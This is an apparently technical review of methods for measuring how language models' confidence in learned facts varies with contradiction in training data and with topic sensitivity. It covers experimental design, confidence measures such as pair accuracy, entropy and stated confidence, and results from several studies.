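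These results count against the idea that models resist learning facts about politics or religion. They are much weaker evidence about confidence, because the curves measure only accuracy. A model that gives the correct name a probability of 0.60 and one that gives it 0.95 will both usually answer correctly. Each category also has only 25 facts, so at 50% accuracy the standard error is 10 percentage points, and a modest gap between politics and science would be hard to see.

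The similar order across models could reflect small but real differences between categories. But every model learned the same 150 facts, so the cause might be the names or the wording instead of the subject. The six categories also do not form a scale of sensitivity. Medicine includes both vaccines and broken wrists, and no raters scored the facts.

*Where Knowledge Collides* varies contradiction but not sensitivity. The paper also uses DynamicQA, a dataset of real facts, to check that its findings carry over to natural conflicts. It divides these facts into those that don't change, those that change over time and those that vary by viewpoint. The last group is closer to controversy, but using real facts reintroduces the problem of unknown contradictions in earlier training text.

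Mun, Sap and Elazar (2026) come closer to including both factors in *LECAT*. They trained a model with 68 million weights from scratch on simple stories, with two invented generalisations added. "Valins are poor" imitates a claim about a social group, and "pezzdens are fast" imitates a claim about objects. Some versions of the corpus contained only plain statements of the generalisation, and others contained only exceptions, such as a valin who is not poor.

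The kind of training text affected the results. One check was whether the model linked the feature to the bare category at least as strongly as to a member with some irrelevant extra detail. The model trained on plain repetition passed this check 90% of the time, and the one trained on exceptions 17%. However, an exception to a generalisation does not contradict it in the way that a second name contradicts the first, and the corpora do not vary the contradiction rate by degrees. Mun and colleagues also average the results over the two generalisations. Even separate results would be weak evidence about social subjects in general, because there is only one example of each kind.

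### The choice of model

The crossed design controls what is in the new text, but the result also depends on the model's earlier training. If a model is trained from scratch on the inquiries, nothing in its training data marks gun control as a sensitive subject. "Gun" and "flood" are just two tokens that appear equally often in the same templates. Swapping them throughout the corpus would change the results only by chance, so the true values of *g* and *d* are 0 by construction. Finding no effect of sensitivity in such a model would therefore not be evidence that sensitivity doesn't matter in a chatbot.

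A pretrained model has learned that gun control is a charged topic from ordinary text, where sensitivity and contradiction occur together. Suppose it is less confident about the Brellin chair than about the Corvane chair, although neither has any contradicting mentions. The model may have learned from thousands of real disputes that claims near the words "gun control" are unreliable. The regression would then attribute the whole gap to sensitivity, even though it came from contradictions in other text.

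Studies of finished models also mix topic sensitivity with contradiction. *ConsistencyAI* (2025), which measures how well a model's factual answers agree across users from different demographic groups, found lower consistency on issues that are politically sensitive or empirically contested. Its examples of less consistent topics are abortion access and housing costs, which it describes as fast-changing and covered by many different sources. Abortion is a charged subject, but changing facts and multiple sources could lower consistency on their own.

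What a gap between sensitive and neutral facts means depends on the model that shows it.

| Model | Possible sources of a gap |
|---|---|
| Trained from scratch on the ten cells | Chance, or a flaw in the matching |
| Trained from scratch, with some subjects heavily disputed elsewhere in the corpus | Contradiction in other facts on the same subject |
| Pretrained base model | Anything ordinary text associates with the subject, including disputes, tone and kinds of source |
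| Post-trained model | The same associations, plus post-training |

### Comparing a model before and after post-training

One way to separate the effect of post-training from inherited associations is to run the experiment on the base and post-trained versions of a model, then subtract the base result from the post-trained one. Both versions share the same pretraining, so they have the same inherited associations. If *g* is −0.2 in the base version and −0.7 in the post-trained version (invented figures), post-training accounts for the extra −0.5. Both runs must include the neutral facts, because post-training may change a model's confidence in everything.

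There is good reason to expect some difference. Osman and colleagues gave base and instruction-tuned versions of three models the same political posts, with multiple-choice questions about whether the model supported or opposed each one. From the base to the instruction-tuned version, the share of neutral answers rose from 3.1% to 22.1% for Gemma, from 0% to 11.4% for Llama and from 5.1% to 16.2% for Qwen. But the study had filtered out uncontroversial posts, so we can't tell whether the rise was specific to charged subjects. The questions also asked for opinions instead of facts, as did the survey questions that OLMo-32B refused.

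Post-training can also make a model more definite. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of models on policy survey questions. Its measure of inconsistency peaks at about 1, when answers are split evenly between conservative and liberal. After instruction tuning, Falcon 3's inconsistency fell from 0.97 to 0.67, and its share of conservative answers fell from 37% to 20%. The base models were at least as inconsistent as the median voter, and every instruction-tuned version was about as consistent as a strong partisan.

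Osman and colleagues report something similar on a smaller scale. When they ignored the answers "neutral" and "not sure", agreement between answers to different wordings of the same question rose after instruction tuning from 70.1% to 73.9% for Llama and from 63.0% to 70.3% for Qwen, and hardly changed for Gemma. Post-training may make a model avoid a question more often but hold a firmer position when it does answer. If both happened with invented facts, the two effects could cancel in *g*. Recording refusals and neutral replies separately from the probabilities of the two names would reveal this.

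Ideally, the researcher would train the base model on the 20,000 sentences and then post-train it, since models learn real facts in that order. That requires a full post-training recipe. It is easier to fine-tune the base version and the released post-trained version separately, but the new sentences can damage what post-training taught. Davidson and colleagues, who used only instruction-tuned models, found that training on plain sentences strongly degraded the models' ability to follow instructions. They solved this by formatting every sentence as a user's message. A base model has no such format, so the two versions would learn the facts from slightly different text. Comparing sensitive facts with neutral ones should remove most of the effect of this difference, provided that the format affects both equally.

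The comparison seems to need a manageable amount of compute. Davidson and colleagues estimate that reproducing their main results takes about 1,000 GPU hours, excluding the search for good training settings. That figure covers eight models through three phases of training. The crossed corpus has about 13 times as many sentences as theirs, but the comparison needs only two versions of one model.

Subtracting the base model's gap from the post-trained model's gap isolates the effect of post-training. It doesn't explain the base model's gap, which may come from contradictions in the pretraining data or from something else about sensitive topics.

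### Creating a disputed subject from scratch

A researcher can test whether old contradictions are enough to produce such a gap by training a model from scratch. The researcher replaces gun control and flood control with 40 meaningless subject words and adds a large set of background facts about each. The background facts have a contradiction rate of 50% for half of the subjects and 0% for the rest. The 1,000 test facts don't change and have the same five contradiction rates for both kinds of subject, but *s* now marks the disputed subjects. If the model is less confident about an uncontradicted test fact on a disputed subject, the cause must be the contradictions in the background facts about that subject.

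An experiment on unreliable sources makes this result plausible. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a model on statements linking made-up aliases to famous people. Each statement began with one of two random strings, used as tags. The training text also contained questions and answers about the aliases. The answers always fit the person named in the statement if it had one tag, and never did if it had the other.

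The model then learned new aliases under both tags, this time without any questions and answers. It answered later questions better when the alias had come with the reliable tag. This difference grew as the tag indicated accuracy more reliably, and it also appeared in models trained from scratch. Krasheninnikov and colleagues ran the experiment 20 times with new aliases, tags and groupings, and the crossed design needs the same kind of reshuffling.

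A subject word could work like one of these tags, but only loosely. The unreliable tag marked statements that were always wrong, whereas on a disputed subject half of the background mentions support the reference answer and no sentence is recognisably false. The model might learn to spread its probability more evenly on such subjects, or it might treat each fact separately and learn nothing about the subject as a whole.

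If a very small model showed no gap, its size could be the reason. Krasheninnikov and colleagues describe the effect as small, and among the Pythia models they fine-tuned, it first became noticeable at a billion parameters. The small models that researchers usually train on invented biographies are well below that. The threshold may not apply to them, though, because the Pythia experiment relied on the model already knowing facts about the famous people.

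Contradiction is only part of what makes a real subject charged, because people also write about such subjects angrily. To test whether tone alone lowers confidence, the same corpus could include a third group of subjects whose background facts never conflict but are written in heated language. The test sentences would have to use calm language for every subject, since Li and colleagues found that a text's style affects which of two conflicting answers a model prefers.

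## Measuring the confidence a model has learned

The regression for the ten cells needs a numerical measure of the model's confidence in each fact. Researchers have several such measures, which can give very different results on the same model. A poor measure can hide the effect of contradiction or make the model appear to prefer the correct answer when it doesn't.

### Measures based on the probability of an answer

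The most direct measure is the answer probability, P(*a*), which is the product of the answer's token probabilities. A low value is hard to interpret because the model may assign a higher probability to Vandrel, may have learned nothing about Tolvik, or may be about to write something else altogether.

The log-likelihood difference compares the reference answer with one rival:

*D* = ln P(Oskerby) − ln P(Vandrel).

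*D* is positive when the model favours Oskerby. It depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, so it is 0.41 whether they are 0.60 and 0.40 or 0.06 and 0.04. Pair accuracy is the fraction of pairs in which *D* is above 0, so it uses only the sign of *D*.

As a formula, the correct share is

*C* = P(reference) / (P(reference) + sum of P(rival) over all listed rivals).

With one rival, the logit of the correct share *C* equals the log-likelihood difference *D*, so regressions on the two are identical. The correct share ignores any probability the model gives to answers outside the list.

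Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability. After rescaling the probabilities of the listed answers so that they add up to 1, it is

*H* = −Σ P(*a*) ln P(*a*).

Entropy is 0 when one answer has all the probability and ln *k* when *k* answers share it equally. It doesn't depend on which answer is correct, so a model that firmly favours the wrong university looks as confident as one that favours the right university just as firmly.

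The table applies the five measures to four made-up cases.

| Probabilities | Answer probability | Log-likelihood difference | Entropy | Wins the pair? | Correct share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oskerby 0.60, Vandrel 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.67 | Yes | 0.60 |
| Oskerby 0.60, Vandrel and three others 0.10 each | 0.60 | 1.79 | 1.23 | Yes | 0.60 |
| Oskerby 0.06, Vandrel 0.04, other text 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.41 | 0.67 | Yes | 0.60 |
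| Oskerby 0.40, Vandrel 0.60 | 0.40 | −0.41 | 0.67 | No | 0.40 |

The answer probability and the log-likelihood difference together distinguish all four cases, which no single column does. It therefore makes sense to save the raw probability of every candidate and calculate the other measures afterwards.

Some measures of confidence can be used even when nobody can list the possible answers. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) describes three that use only the probabilities of the next token: the average entropy over the tokens of a reply, the probability of the most likely token, and the gap in probability between the two most likely tokens. However, these measures also pick up uncertainty about wording. A model that splits its probability between "Oskerby" and "the University of Oskerby" looks unsure, although both name the same place.

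### Why pair accuracy exaggerates a preference

Suppose half of the mentions of a fact are correct and the rest are split evenly among ten rival answers. A model that only matches frequencies gives the reference answer a probability of 0.50 and each rival 0.05. The reference answer has the higher probability in all ten comparisons, so the model's pair accuracy is 100%, even though half of its probability is on wrong answers.

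More generally, let *c* be the contradiction rate and *k* the number of equally common rivals. Under frequency matching, the reference answer gets 1 − *c* and each rival gets *c*/*k*. The reference answer wins whenever 1 − *c* > *c*/*k*, which simplifies to

*c* < *k*/(*k* + 1).

With one rival answer, the model prefers the correct answer only if fewer than 50% of the mentions are wrong. With ten rivals that appear equally often, it prefers the correct answer until about 91% of the mentions are wrong. A researcher can therefore raise pair accuracy just by splitting the same number of wrong mentions among more rivals.

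Pair accuracy is also poorly suited to plotting confidence against contradiction rate, because it would make a steady decline look like no effect followed by a sudden drop. If there is one rival answer, a model that matches the frequencies in its training data gives the reference answer probabilities of 0.90, 0.75 and 0.60 at contradiction rates of 10, 25 and 40%. Its pair accuracy is 100% at all three rates, then falls to chance at 50%.

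Marking the model's most probable answer right or wrong has the same weakness. If one answer has a probability of 0.50 and ten others have 0.05 each, the model writes the first one every time.

### Krestnikov's comparison of the measures

Krestnikov measured the size of the exaggeration by scoring the same models in three ways. The training text was the denoising corpus, which gives one correct and one incorrect solution to each problem. The problems cover multi-step arithmetic, factoring, equations and differentiation, and the solutions show each step. In one example, the correct solution simplifies 3(2*x* + 5) − 4*x* to 2*x* + 15, while the incorrect one has an error in the last step and ends with 2*x* + 11.

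The models have a GPT-2-like design and between 3.5 million and 86 million weights. They process text one character at a time. Krestnikov trained each size four times from different random starting points and tested the models on problems from the training corpus, where the frequencies are known exactly.

The first score is the correct solution's share of the probability when compared with every wrong solution the generator could have produced for the problem. The second compares the correct solution with only the wrong solution in the corpus. Frequency matching gives exactly 50% on both scores. The third is pair accuracy, which measures how often the correct solution has a higher average log-probability per token than the wrong solution in the corpus.

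The last column of the table comes from a separate control, in which Krestnikov trained models of the same four sizes on text without any false rule.

| Weights | Correct share, all listed errors | Correct share, the one error present | Pair accuracy | Correct share after training without a false rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 65.5% | 71.7% | 64.1% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 76.0% | 84.1% | 93.2% |
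| 26 million | 44.1% | 80.3% | 89.2% | 97.3% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 77.6% | 87.4% | 99.7% |

At 86 million weights, the correct solution is 9.0 points above frequency matching on the full list and 27.6 points above it against the single error. Pair accuracy is 37.4 points above chance. The two narrower measures therefore overstate the preference for the correct solution by a factor of three to four. At the smaller sizes, they show a strong preference where the full list shows none.

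The second measure is probably so far above the first because the model hasn't memorised which error belongs to which problem. It therefore spreads probability over many plausible errors, even though each problem has only one wrong solution in the corpus. The same could happen with biographies. If a model gives Oskerby 0.60, Vandrel 0.20 and the other universities 0.20 between them, the correct answer's share is 0.75 against Vandrel alone but 0.60 against the full list.

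This mistake affected Krestnikov's own work. The first version of the paper relied on an experiment in which adding a second false rule raised pair accuracy from 47% to 79% but moved the correct share by 0.1 points on the same models. The current version withdraws the experiment as evidence of a preference and keeps it to show how much pair accuracy can rise while the correct share barely changes.

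The last column shows a different fault in the full list. A model trained without false rules should have a correct share of 100%. The largest model comes close, but the smallest assigns more than a third of its probability to solutions that never occurred in training. The 18.6% in the first row is therefore weak evidence that small models prefer errors. Subtracting the probability assigned to these unseen solutions wouldn't correct the figure, because the control used a different list of wrong answers.

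A longer list makes the leak worse. Krestnikov also used Wikipedia paragraphs in which a single name had about 2,800 possible replacements. A model with 86 million weights, trained on the unaltered text, gave the correct name only 5.6% of the total probability it assigned to names on the list. Lists of 25 or 200 universities for invented biographies fall between these extremes, so the researcher should train a control model on uncontradicted biographies and score it with the same list. Facts with a contradiction rate of 0 in the main corpus are not quite a substitute, since contradictions about other people might affect the model's confidence in them.

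The correct share can fall below the frequency-matching value either because the model favours the rivals or because it has not learned the correct answer well enough to prefer it. Krestnikov therefore treats only values clearly above frequency matching as unambiguous.

### End markers and fixed lists of answers

A correct share is only as accurate as the probabilities used to calculate it. The manual by Marques and colleagues for a University of Campinas toolkit explains two precautions in detail. It reports no results, so the case for these precautions rests on their logic rather than measured improvement.

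The first precaution is to end every answer with a marker, in this case a line break. Without one, the probability of writing "2" can include the probability of writing "20", because "20" also begins with "2". The same can happen with names. Earlier, the model gave "Osker" a probability of 0.75 and the full name "Oskerby" 0.60. If there were also a university called Osker, its probability would appear to be 0.75, higher than Oskerby's. With the marker, it can be at most 0.15, because 0.60 of the 0.75 belongs to Oskerby.

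The toolkit trains the model on exactly the text it later measures, including the marker. In biography sentences that end with the university, the full stop can serve as the marker.

The marker also removes a reason for averaging over tokens. The first version of the toolkit used the mean log-probability per token so that long answers would not be at a disadvantage. The current version uses the sum, because a mean per token is not the probability of any event. Suppose a two-token name and a four-token name each have a probability of 0.40. Their averages correspond to probabilities of 0.63 and 0.80 per token, so the longer name looks much more likely even though the two are equally likely.

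Summing has its own drawback, since longer answers tend to have lower probabilities. In Krestnikov's tests with errors from a single consistent rule, the wrong solutions were on average 0.58 characters shorter than the correct ones. For the smallest model, the correct share was 43.5% across all problems and 46.7% when the solutions had equal length. The crossed design avoids this problem by matching the lengths in advance.

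The second precaution is to use the same list of candidate answers throughout. Suppose a model gives Oskerby a probability of 0.30, Vandrel 0.20 and a third university 0.10. The correct share of Oskerby is 0.60 if the list has only the first two universities and 0.50 if it has all three, although the model is the same. Marques and colleagues use the numbers from 2 to 36 as the candidate answers for every model and every sum.

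This list also includes the numbers 19 to 36, which can't be right because two single digits never add up to more than 18. The probability on these numbers shows how far the false training text has moved the model away from correct arithmetic. A biography list can similarly include universities that no sentence links to Tolvik, and any probability on them is leak.

### Yes/no verification

Another approach is to ask the model whether a statement is true. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (2024) discusses two ways of turning the reply into a number. The simpler one takes the probability of the token "Yes". But a model can also agree by writing "yes" or "sure", so the second adds up the alternatives:

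*V* = P(words meaning yes) / (P(words meaning yes) + P(words meaning no)).

This needs no list of universities, and the model doesn't have to produce the name. However, a model may simply tend to agree. It could give *V* = 0.90 for Oskerby and 0.85 for Vandrel, although Tolvik took only one degree. Davidson and colleagues saw something like this when their models went on accepting an old answer after learning a new one. Asking about every candidate would reveal the problem, because the values for answers that exclude one another should not add up to more than 1. The test doesn't work on a model trained from scratch on biographies unless its training text includes questions with yes-or-no answers.

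Results vary a good deal even among models that can answer questions. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) compared several confidence measures on trivia questions using the Brier score, a mean squared error, so lower is better. The paper's version of yes/no verification scored 0.170 for Olmo-3-7B, against 0.275 for random guesses, but 0.325 for Qwen3-8B, worse than the 0.287 for random guesses. For gpt-oss-20b it was only slightly better than guessing.

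A probe, which is a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations, did best for all three models, with scores between 0.10 and 0.12. It may detect information that the model's replies leave out. But training a probe requires examples with known answers, and the experimenter then has to check that it also works on contradicted facts.

### Is the probability of an answer a degree of belief?

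So far, "confidence" has meant a model's tendency to produce an answer. Wagner and Abend (2026) argue in *Express Your Doubts* that researchers should not treat this tendency as the model's estimate of how likely the answer is to be true.

Wagner and Abend use the example of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. A model that imitates text about coin tosses may write "heads" too often, because people mention heads more. A model that tries to predict the next toss correctly should write "heads" every time, giving it a probability of 1. Since neither model's rate of writing "heads" matches the coin's chance of landing heads, Wagner and Abend recommend asking the model to report a probability.

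The second case matters most for chatbots. Post-training rewards good answers, so the best policy for a model that is 60% sure of Oskerby is to say "Oskerby" every time. Researchers often describe the resulting high probabilities as overconfidence, but Wagner and Abend think this is a category error, since the probability that a model gives an answer was never supposed to match the probability that the answer is right.

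In a survey of American adults, about 10% said the Earth is flat. A model that gave "flat" a probability of 0.10 would match how many people hold that belief, not the evidence for it. A model trained on contradictory text has the same problem if its confidence matches how often each claim appears.

In *Are language models rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) base the strength of a model's beliefs on its next-token probabilities, but they argue that some models have no beliefs to measure. A belief is defective if it is false, but a model succeeds in pretraining by predicting the text correctly, even where the text is false. On this view, a purely pretrained model may have no beliefs. Post-training can change that if it rewards truthfulness, and other kinds of training might too.

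The two papers disagree most about post-trained models, where Hofweber and colleagues find beliefs most plausible and Wagner and Abend most distrust the token probabilities. They agree on the main point about pretrained models, which is that giving Oskerby a probability of 0.60 doesn't show that the model believes to degree 0.60 that Tolvik studied there.

A calculation also shows why 0.60 may be the wrong degree of belief. Suppose that 12 sentences name Oskerby and 8 name Vandrel, that one of the two must be right, and that each sentence independently has a 60% chance of being correct. The four extra sentences for Oskerby give odds of 1.5⁴, or about 5 to 1, which justifies 84% confidence. If each sentence were 90% reliable, the odds would be 6,561 to 1. The confidence of a model that exaggerates the majority answer, with *b* above 1 in the regression, could therefore be more justified than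 that of a model that matches frequencies. Real sources often copy each other, which weakens the case for such high confidence.

An experiment can still measure how contradiction changes what a model writes, but comparing a base model with its post-trained version is harder. If the probability of Oskerby rises from 0.60 to 0.95 after post-training, the model may have switched from imitating text to giving its best guess, without any new evidence about Tolvik. Changing the prompt from "Maren Tolvik took her degree at" to "Where did Maren Tolvik take her degree?" could have a similar effect, because the question calls for the best answer rather than a continuation. The base and post-trained models should therefore get the same prompts.

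### Confidence and stability

People usually expect a confident belief to be hard to change, but a single probability doesn't measure how hard it is to change. Under frequency matching, a model has a confidence of 0.60 in a fact with 12 supporting and 8 contradicting mentions, and the same confidence in a fact with 1,200 and 800. Ten more contradicting mentions would lower its confidence in the first fact to 0.40 but leave the second at 0.60 to two decimal places.

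In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) tested how closely confidence and stability are related in existing models. They paired a claim that a model accepts with every other claim in the same domain that the model does not reject. The first claim's stability is the share of those pairings in which its probability stays above a threshold when the other claim is assumed. They used a probe to read the probabilities from the model's activations.

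Across 12 instruction-tuned models, the probability a model assigned to a claim explained a median of 46% of the variation in stability for claims about the locations of cities, 39% for the uses of medicines and 47% for the meanings of words. Some of the remaining variation must be measurement error, but the same claims tended to be unusually stable or fragile in different models, so it can't all be noise within individual models.

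Dies and colleagues then matched claims that had similar probabilities but different stability, and challenged the model's answer three times. The probabilities of the less stable claims moved more on average in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and domain, but the differences were small, with medians between 0.011 and 0.026. The 95% interval was entirely on the expected side of zero in only 11 combinations, and entirely on the other side in one. Movement here includes increases in confidence as well as decreases. These results are decent evidence that confidence and stability differ, but weak evidence that this measure of stability predicts much about a conversation.

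How a model acquires a fact may matter more. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) gave models false facts, such as that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They put the fact in the prompt for some models and fine-tuned others on synthetic documents that mention it. Both kinds used the false temperature when estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. When another model argued against the fact, the prompted models often gave it up, while the fine-tuned ones mostly kept it. Fine-tuned facts that conflict with basic knowledge of the world were still brittle.

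That is encouraging for experiments that teach invented facts through training, because Tolvik's university doesn't conflict with anything the model has already learned. The same challenges could test whether two answers given with equal confidence are equally easy to change when the model learned one from contradictory mentions and the other from too few.

### Confidence stated in words

The simplest method is to ask the model how sure it is. If it writes "85%", its stated confidence is 0.85. This method can be used with any chatbot, including those whose developers hide the token probabilities, but small models are very bad at reporting their confidence.

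*Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Cacioli, 2026) tested seven instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion weights on 524 trivia questions. Each model had to answer and then state its confidence from 0 to 100. On average, 91.7% of the stated values were 95 or higher, although the models answered 59–76% of the questions correctly. Two models never gave a value below 50. All seven failed a test of whether the numbers carried enough information to be worth calibrating.

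Replacing the numbers with ten categories, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", did not help. The new prompt disrupted the models' answers, and accuracy fell below 5% in five of the seven. Cacioli used only one prompt of each kind and always took the most probable reply, so better prompts might work. But an experimenter who relied on the simple numeric prompt could easily get a stated confidence of 95% whether a fact's contradiction rate was 0, 10 or 40%, and wrongly conclude that contradiction has no effect.

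The models do seem to contain better information about whether their answers are correct than their stated confidence reflects. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), Cacioli tested how often each measure of confidence in Google's Gemma 3 4B rated a correct answer above an incorrect one, where chance is 0.50. Stated confidence scored 0.554, the entropy of the first token 0.701, and the best probe 0.837.

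Counting how many of ten sampled replies were correct scored 0.999, but that score is inflated because the count requires the answer key. Sampling is still useful when the model's probabilities are hidden, because the share of replies that name Oskerby estimates the probability the model gives that answer. With ten replies and a true probability of 0.60, the standard error is about 0.15, so a hundred replies would be better.

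Cacioli also tried to train the model to state its confidence better. The planned version used only questions that the model usually got right, so nearly all the training examples gave a confidence of 95%, and the score fell to 0.509. A second, unplanned attempt included the questions the model got wrong and raised the score to 0.774. But the model then gave a confidence of either 5% or 95% almost every time, and its accuracy on the trivia questions dropped from 57.2% to 49.7%. Confidence stated this way could not show a gradual decline as contradictions increase.

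Base models are no easier to use, because the smaller ones often state confidence values clustered around 8 or 10 (*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, 2026). The same paper found that token probabilities in larger instruction-tuned models were often close to 1, which is a reason to analyse probabilities on the logit scale. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) asked for confidence on different number scales and with the words "probability", "certainty" and "confidence". It found that stated confidence was less stable when the request for confidence changed than when the request for the answer changed.

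Asking a model to state its confidence can change its answer. In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026), models that had to state their confidence were on average easier to persuade in 12 of 18 combinations of model and dataset. When a model changed its answer, its stated confidence had usually been falling over the previous rounds. *Geometric Parrots* (2026) found no such warning in models that handle images and text. Repeating the same assertion three times could make a model abandon a correct answer, but its average stated confidence never moved by more than 0.079 on a scale from 0 to 1. A researcher who wants both kinds of measurement should therefore record the answer probabilities in a separate session, before asking for any stated confidence.

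More capable models are better at stating their confidence. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* reports Brier scores for stated confidence on trivia of 0.120 for gpt-oss-20b and 0.272 for Olmo-3-7B, which is about as bad as guessing. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) inferred a model's belief about a case from many different responses, then measured how much of that belief's predictive power a single stated probability could recover. The stated probability recovered over 90% for the best models and much less for weak ones. Stated confidence may therefore be a reasonable measure for a leading chatbot, but not for the small models that researchers can afford to train on invented facts.

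## How confidence changes as contradiction rises

The natural baseline for a curve of confidence against contradiction rate is frequency matching, where the model gives each answer a probability equal to its share of the training statements on that question. Several experiments have measured parts of the curve, but most record which answer the model favors instead of how probable it is, and they don't all define contradiction rate the same way.

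### Why frequency matching is the baseline

Pretraining adjusts a model's weights to lower its cross-entropy loss. At each position in the text, the loss is −log₂ of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.50 gives a loss of 1 bit, and 0.25 gives a loss of 2 bits.

Suppose every mention of Tolvik's degree names either Oskerby or Vandrel, and a share *c* of them names Vandrel. If the model gives Oskerby a probability of *q* and Vandrel 1 − *q*, its average loss on these names is

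*L*(*q*) = −(1 − *c*) log₂ *q* − *c* log₂(1 − *q*).

Setting the derivative to zero gives

(1 − *c*)/*q* = *c*/(1 − *q*),

and therefore *q* = 1 − *c*. At a contradiction rate of 25%, the loss is lowest when Oskerby has a probability of 0.75. The loss is then 0.81 bits, which is the entropy of a 75–25 split (0.56 with natural logarithms). More training can't reduce it further, because nothing earlier in the sentence shows which name will follow. With more than two possible answers, the same calculation gives each answer its own share of the mentions.

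The loss is nearly flat around its minimum. At a contradiction rate of 25%, giving Oskerby a probability of 0.70 or 0.80 instead of 0.75 raises the loss by only about 0.01 bits, while giving it 0.95 raises the loss by 0.32 bits. Training therefore discourages serious overconfidence but does little to correct small errors, so a real model could easily differ from the baseline by a few percentage points.

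The derivation also depends on three conditions. First, the model must have learned the fact. If it hasn't, it will spread its probability over all the universities on the list, and its curve will be low and flat whatever the contradiction rate. Second, the sentence must contain no clue to the answer, such as a template that always appears with Vandrel. Third, the model must have no earlier support for either answer, which rules out most real facts.

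### One rival or six

If a model matches the frequencies in its training data, the probability of the reference answer depends only on how often that answer appears, but whether it ranks first also depends on how the contradicting mentions are divided. Suppose the reference answer is Oskerby and 60% of the mentions contradict it. If those mentions all name Vandrel, Vandrel has a probability of 0.60 and Oskerby has 0.40. If they are split equally among six other universities, each of those has 0.10 and Oskerby ranks first with 0.40.

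Oskerby's correct share is 0.40 in both cases, but its pair accuracy is 0% with one rival and 100% with six. A model that always writes its most probable answer will write "Vandrel" in the first case and "Oskerby" in the second. Entropy rises from 0.97 to 2.52 bits, so by that measure the model is much less certain in the case where it answers correctly.

With six equally common rivals, Oskerby stays the most probable answer until about 86% of the mentions contradict it.

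### More errors for each correct solution

Krestnikov measured how the correct share changes when each correct mathematical solution appears alongside one, two or four random errors. The results are averages over two training runs of a model with 86 million weights.

| Random errors per correct solution | Contradiction rate | Correct share under frequency matching | Measured correct share | Measured, solutions of equal length | Pair accuracy |
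|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50.0% | 56.3% | 57.3% | 88.7% |
| 2 | 67% | 33.3% | 44.9% | 40.9% | 79.4% |
| 4 | 80% | 20.0% | 36.1% | 31.4% | 76.3% |

The 56.3% is below the 59.0% reported earlier for the same model size because this test includes problems whose solution texts overlap with those of other problems. The stricter test left these problems out.

Confidence in the correct solution falls as errors become more common, but more slowly than frequency matching predicts. With four wrong solutions for every correct one, confidence is 16.1 points above that baseline. Some of this gap comes from length, since wrong and correct solutions differ in average length. When all the solutions to a problem are equally long, the gap is 11.4 points.

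Fitting the regression for the ten cells to these figures gives a slope *b* of about 0.6, or about 0.8 for solutions of equal length, whereas frequency matching would give 1. But the slope comes from only three points and two training runs, and Krestnikov claims only that the preference for the correct solution does not shrink as errors increase.

The equal-length figures also fit a simpler description, in which the model gives the correct solution 13.5% of the probability outright and divides the rest in proportion to how often each solution appears in training. The correct solution's share would then be 56.8%, 42.3% and 30.8%, close to the measured 57.3%, 40.9% and 31.4%. The extra 13.5% could come from the rules of arithmetic. If so, it should disappear for invented biographies, and the model's probabilities should simply match the frequencies.

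The amount of training is another possible cause, because the model may have made fewer passes over the larger files. It would then have memorised the errors less well and relied more on the general rules. To test this, a researcher could train on every version of the corpus for the same number of passes.

For smaller models, Krestnikov reports only pair accuracy at these ratios. In an earlier set of runs, pair accuracy fell at every model size as errors were added, from 65.3% to 56.6% for the smallest model and from 85.2% to 65.8% for the largest. The largest model's correct shares fall more slowly than the baseline, so they don't support concluding from pair accuracy alone that the models' preference for correct solutions weakens as contradictions increase.

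### One false rule in growing proportions

Krestnikov also trained models with 3.5 million weights on corpora in which all the wrong solutions to a type of problem follow the same false rule, so each problem has only one wrong solution. The score is the share of new test problems on which the model rated the wrong solution above the correct one.

| Wrong solutions in the corpus | Wrong solution preferred |
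|---|---|
| 50% | 52.8% |
| 60% | 72.2% |
| 70% | 85.3% |
| 80% | 90.4% |

The right-hand column is higher than the left in every row, but the two measure different things, so the gap doesn't show that the models exaggerate the majority. The right-hand column gives the percentage of problems on which the model preferred the wrong solution. A model that matched frequencies perfectly would prefer the wrong solution on every problem once more than half of the solutions were wrong, so 72.2% is low by that standard.

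Variation between problems could explain the shortfall. When 60% of the solutions are wrong, frequency matching predicts an average log-likelihood difference of ln(0.40/0.60), or −0.41. If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.69 across problems, the wrong solution has the higher likelihood 72% of the time. The results at 70% and 80% also fit frequency matching if the standard deviations are 0.81 and 1.06.

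A model that exaggerates the majority could produce the same table, because doubling both the average difference and the scatter leaves all the percentages unchanged. The results show that the preferred answer follows the majority when there is one false rule, but not how confident the models are in that answer.

The 60% here is also a rate for the whole corpus, not for any single problem. The model chooses between two rules for solving a new problem, whereas a model trained on contradictory biographies has to recall two answers about the same person.

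### An even split between two biographies

*Where Knowledge Collides* measures recall of this kind, but only at a contradiction rate of 50%. The researchers track the model's uncertainty across its layers with the logit lens, which converts a layer's activations into next-token probabilities as if that layer were the last.

In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, entropy falls in the same way up to about layer 40 whether or not the model was trained on the contradicting biographies. After that, it keeps falling towards 0 in the model trained without them but rises towards 1 in the model trained with them. The other three language models show a broadly similar pattern.

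If entropy is measured in bits, frequency matching predicts a value of 1, because an even split between two answers has an entropy of 1 bit. The paper does not state the base of its logarithms. With natural logarithms, an even split has an entropy of 0.69, so a value near 1 would mean that the model also gives some probability to other names.

The answers are also divided about evenly overall. The model gave the answer from the contradicting biography for 474 to 503 of the 1,000 conflicted people, depending on the model and the test. In GPT-2 XL, the average difference between the probabilities of the two answers was 0.017.

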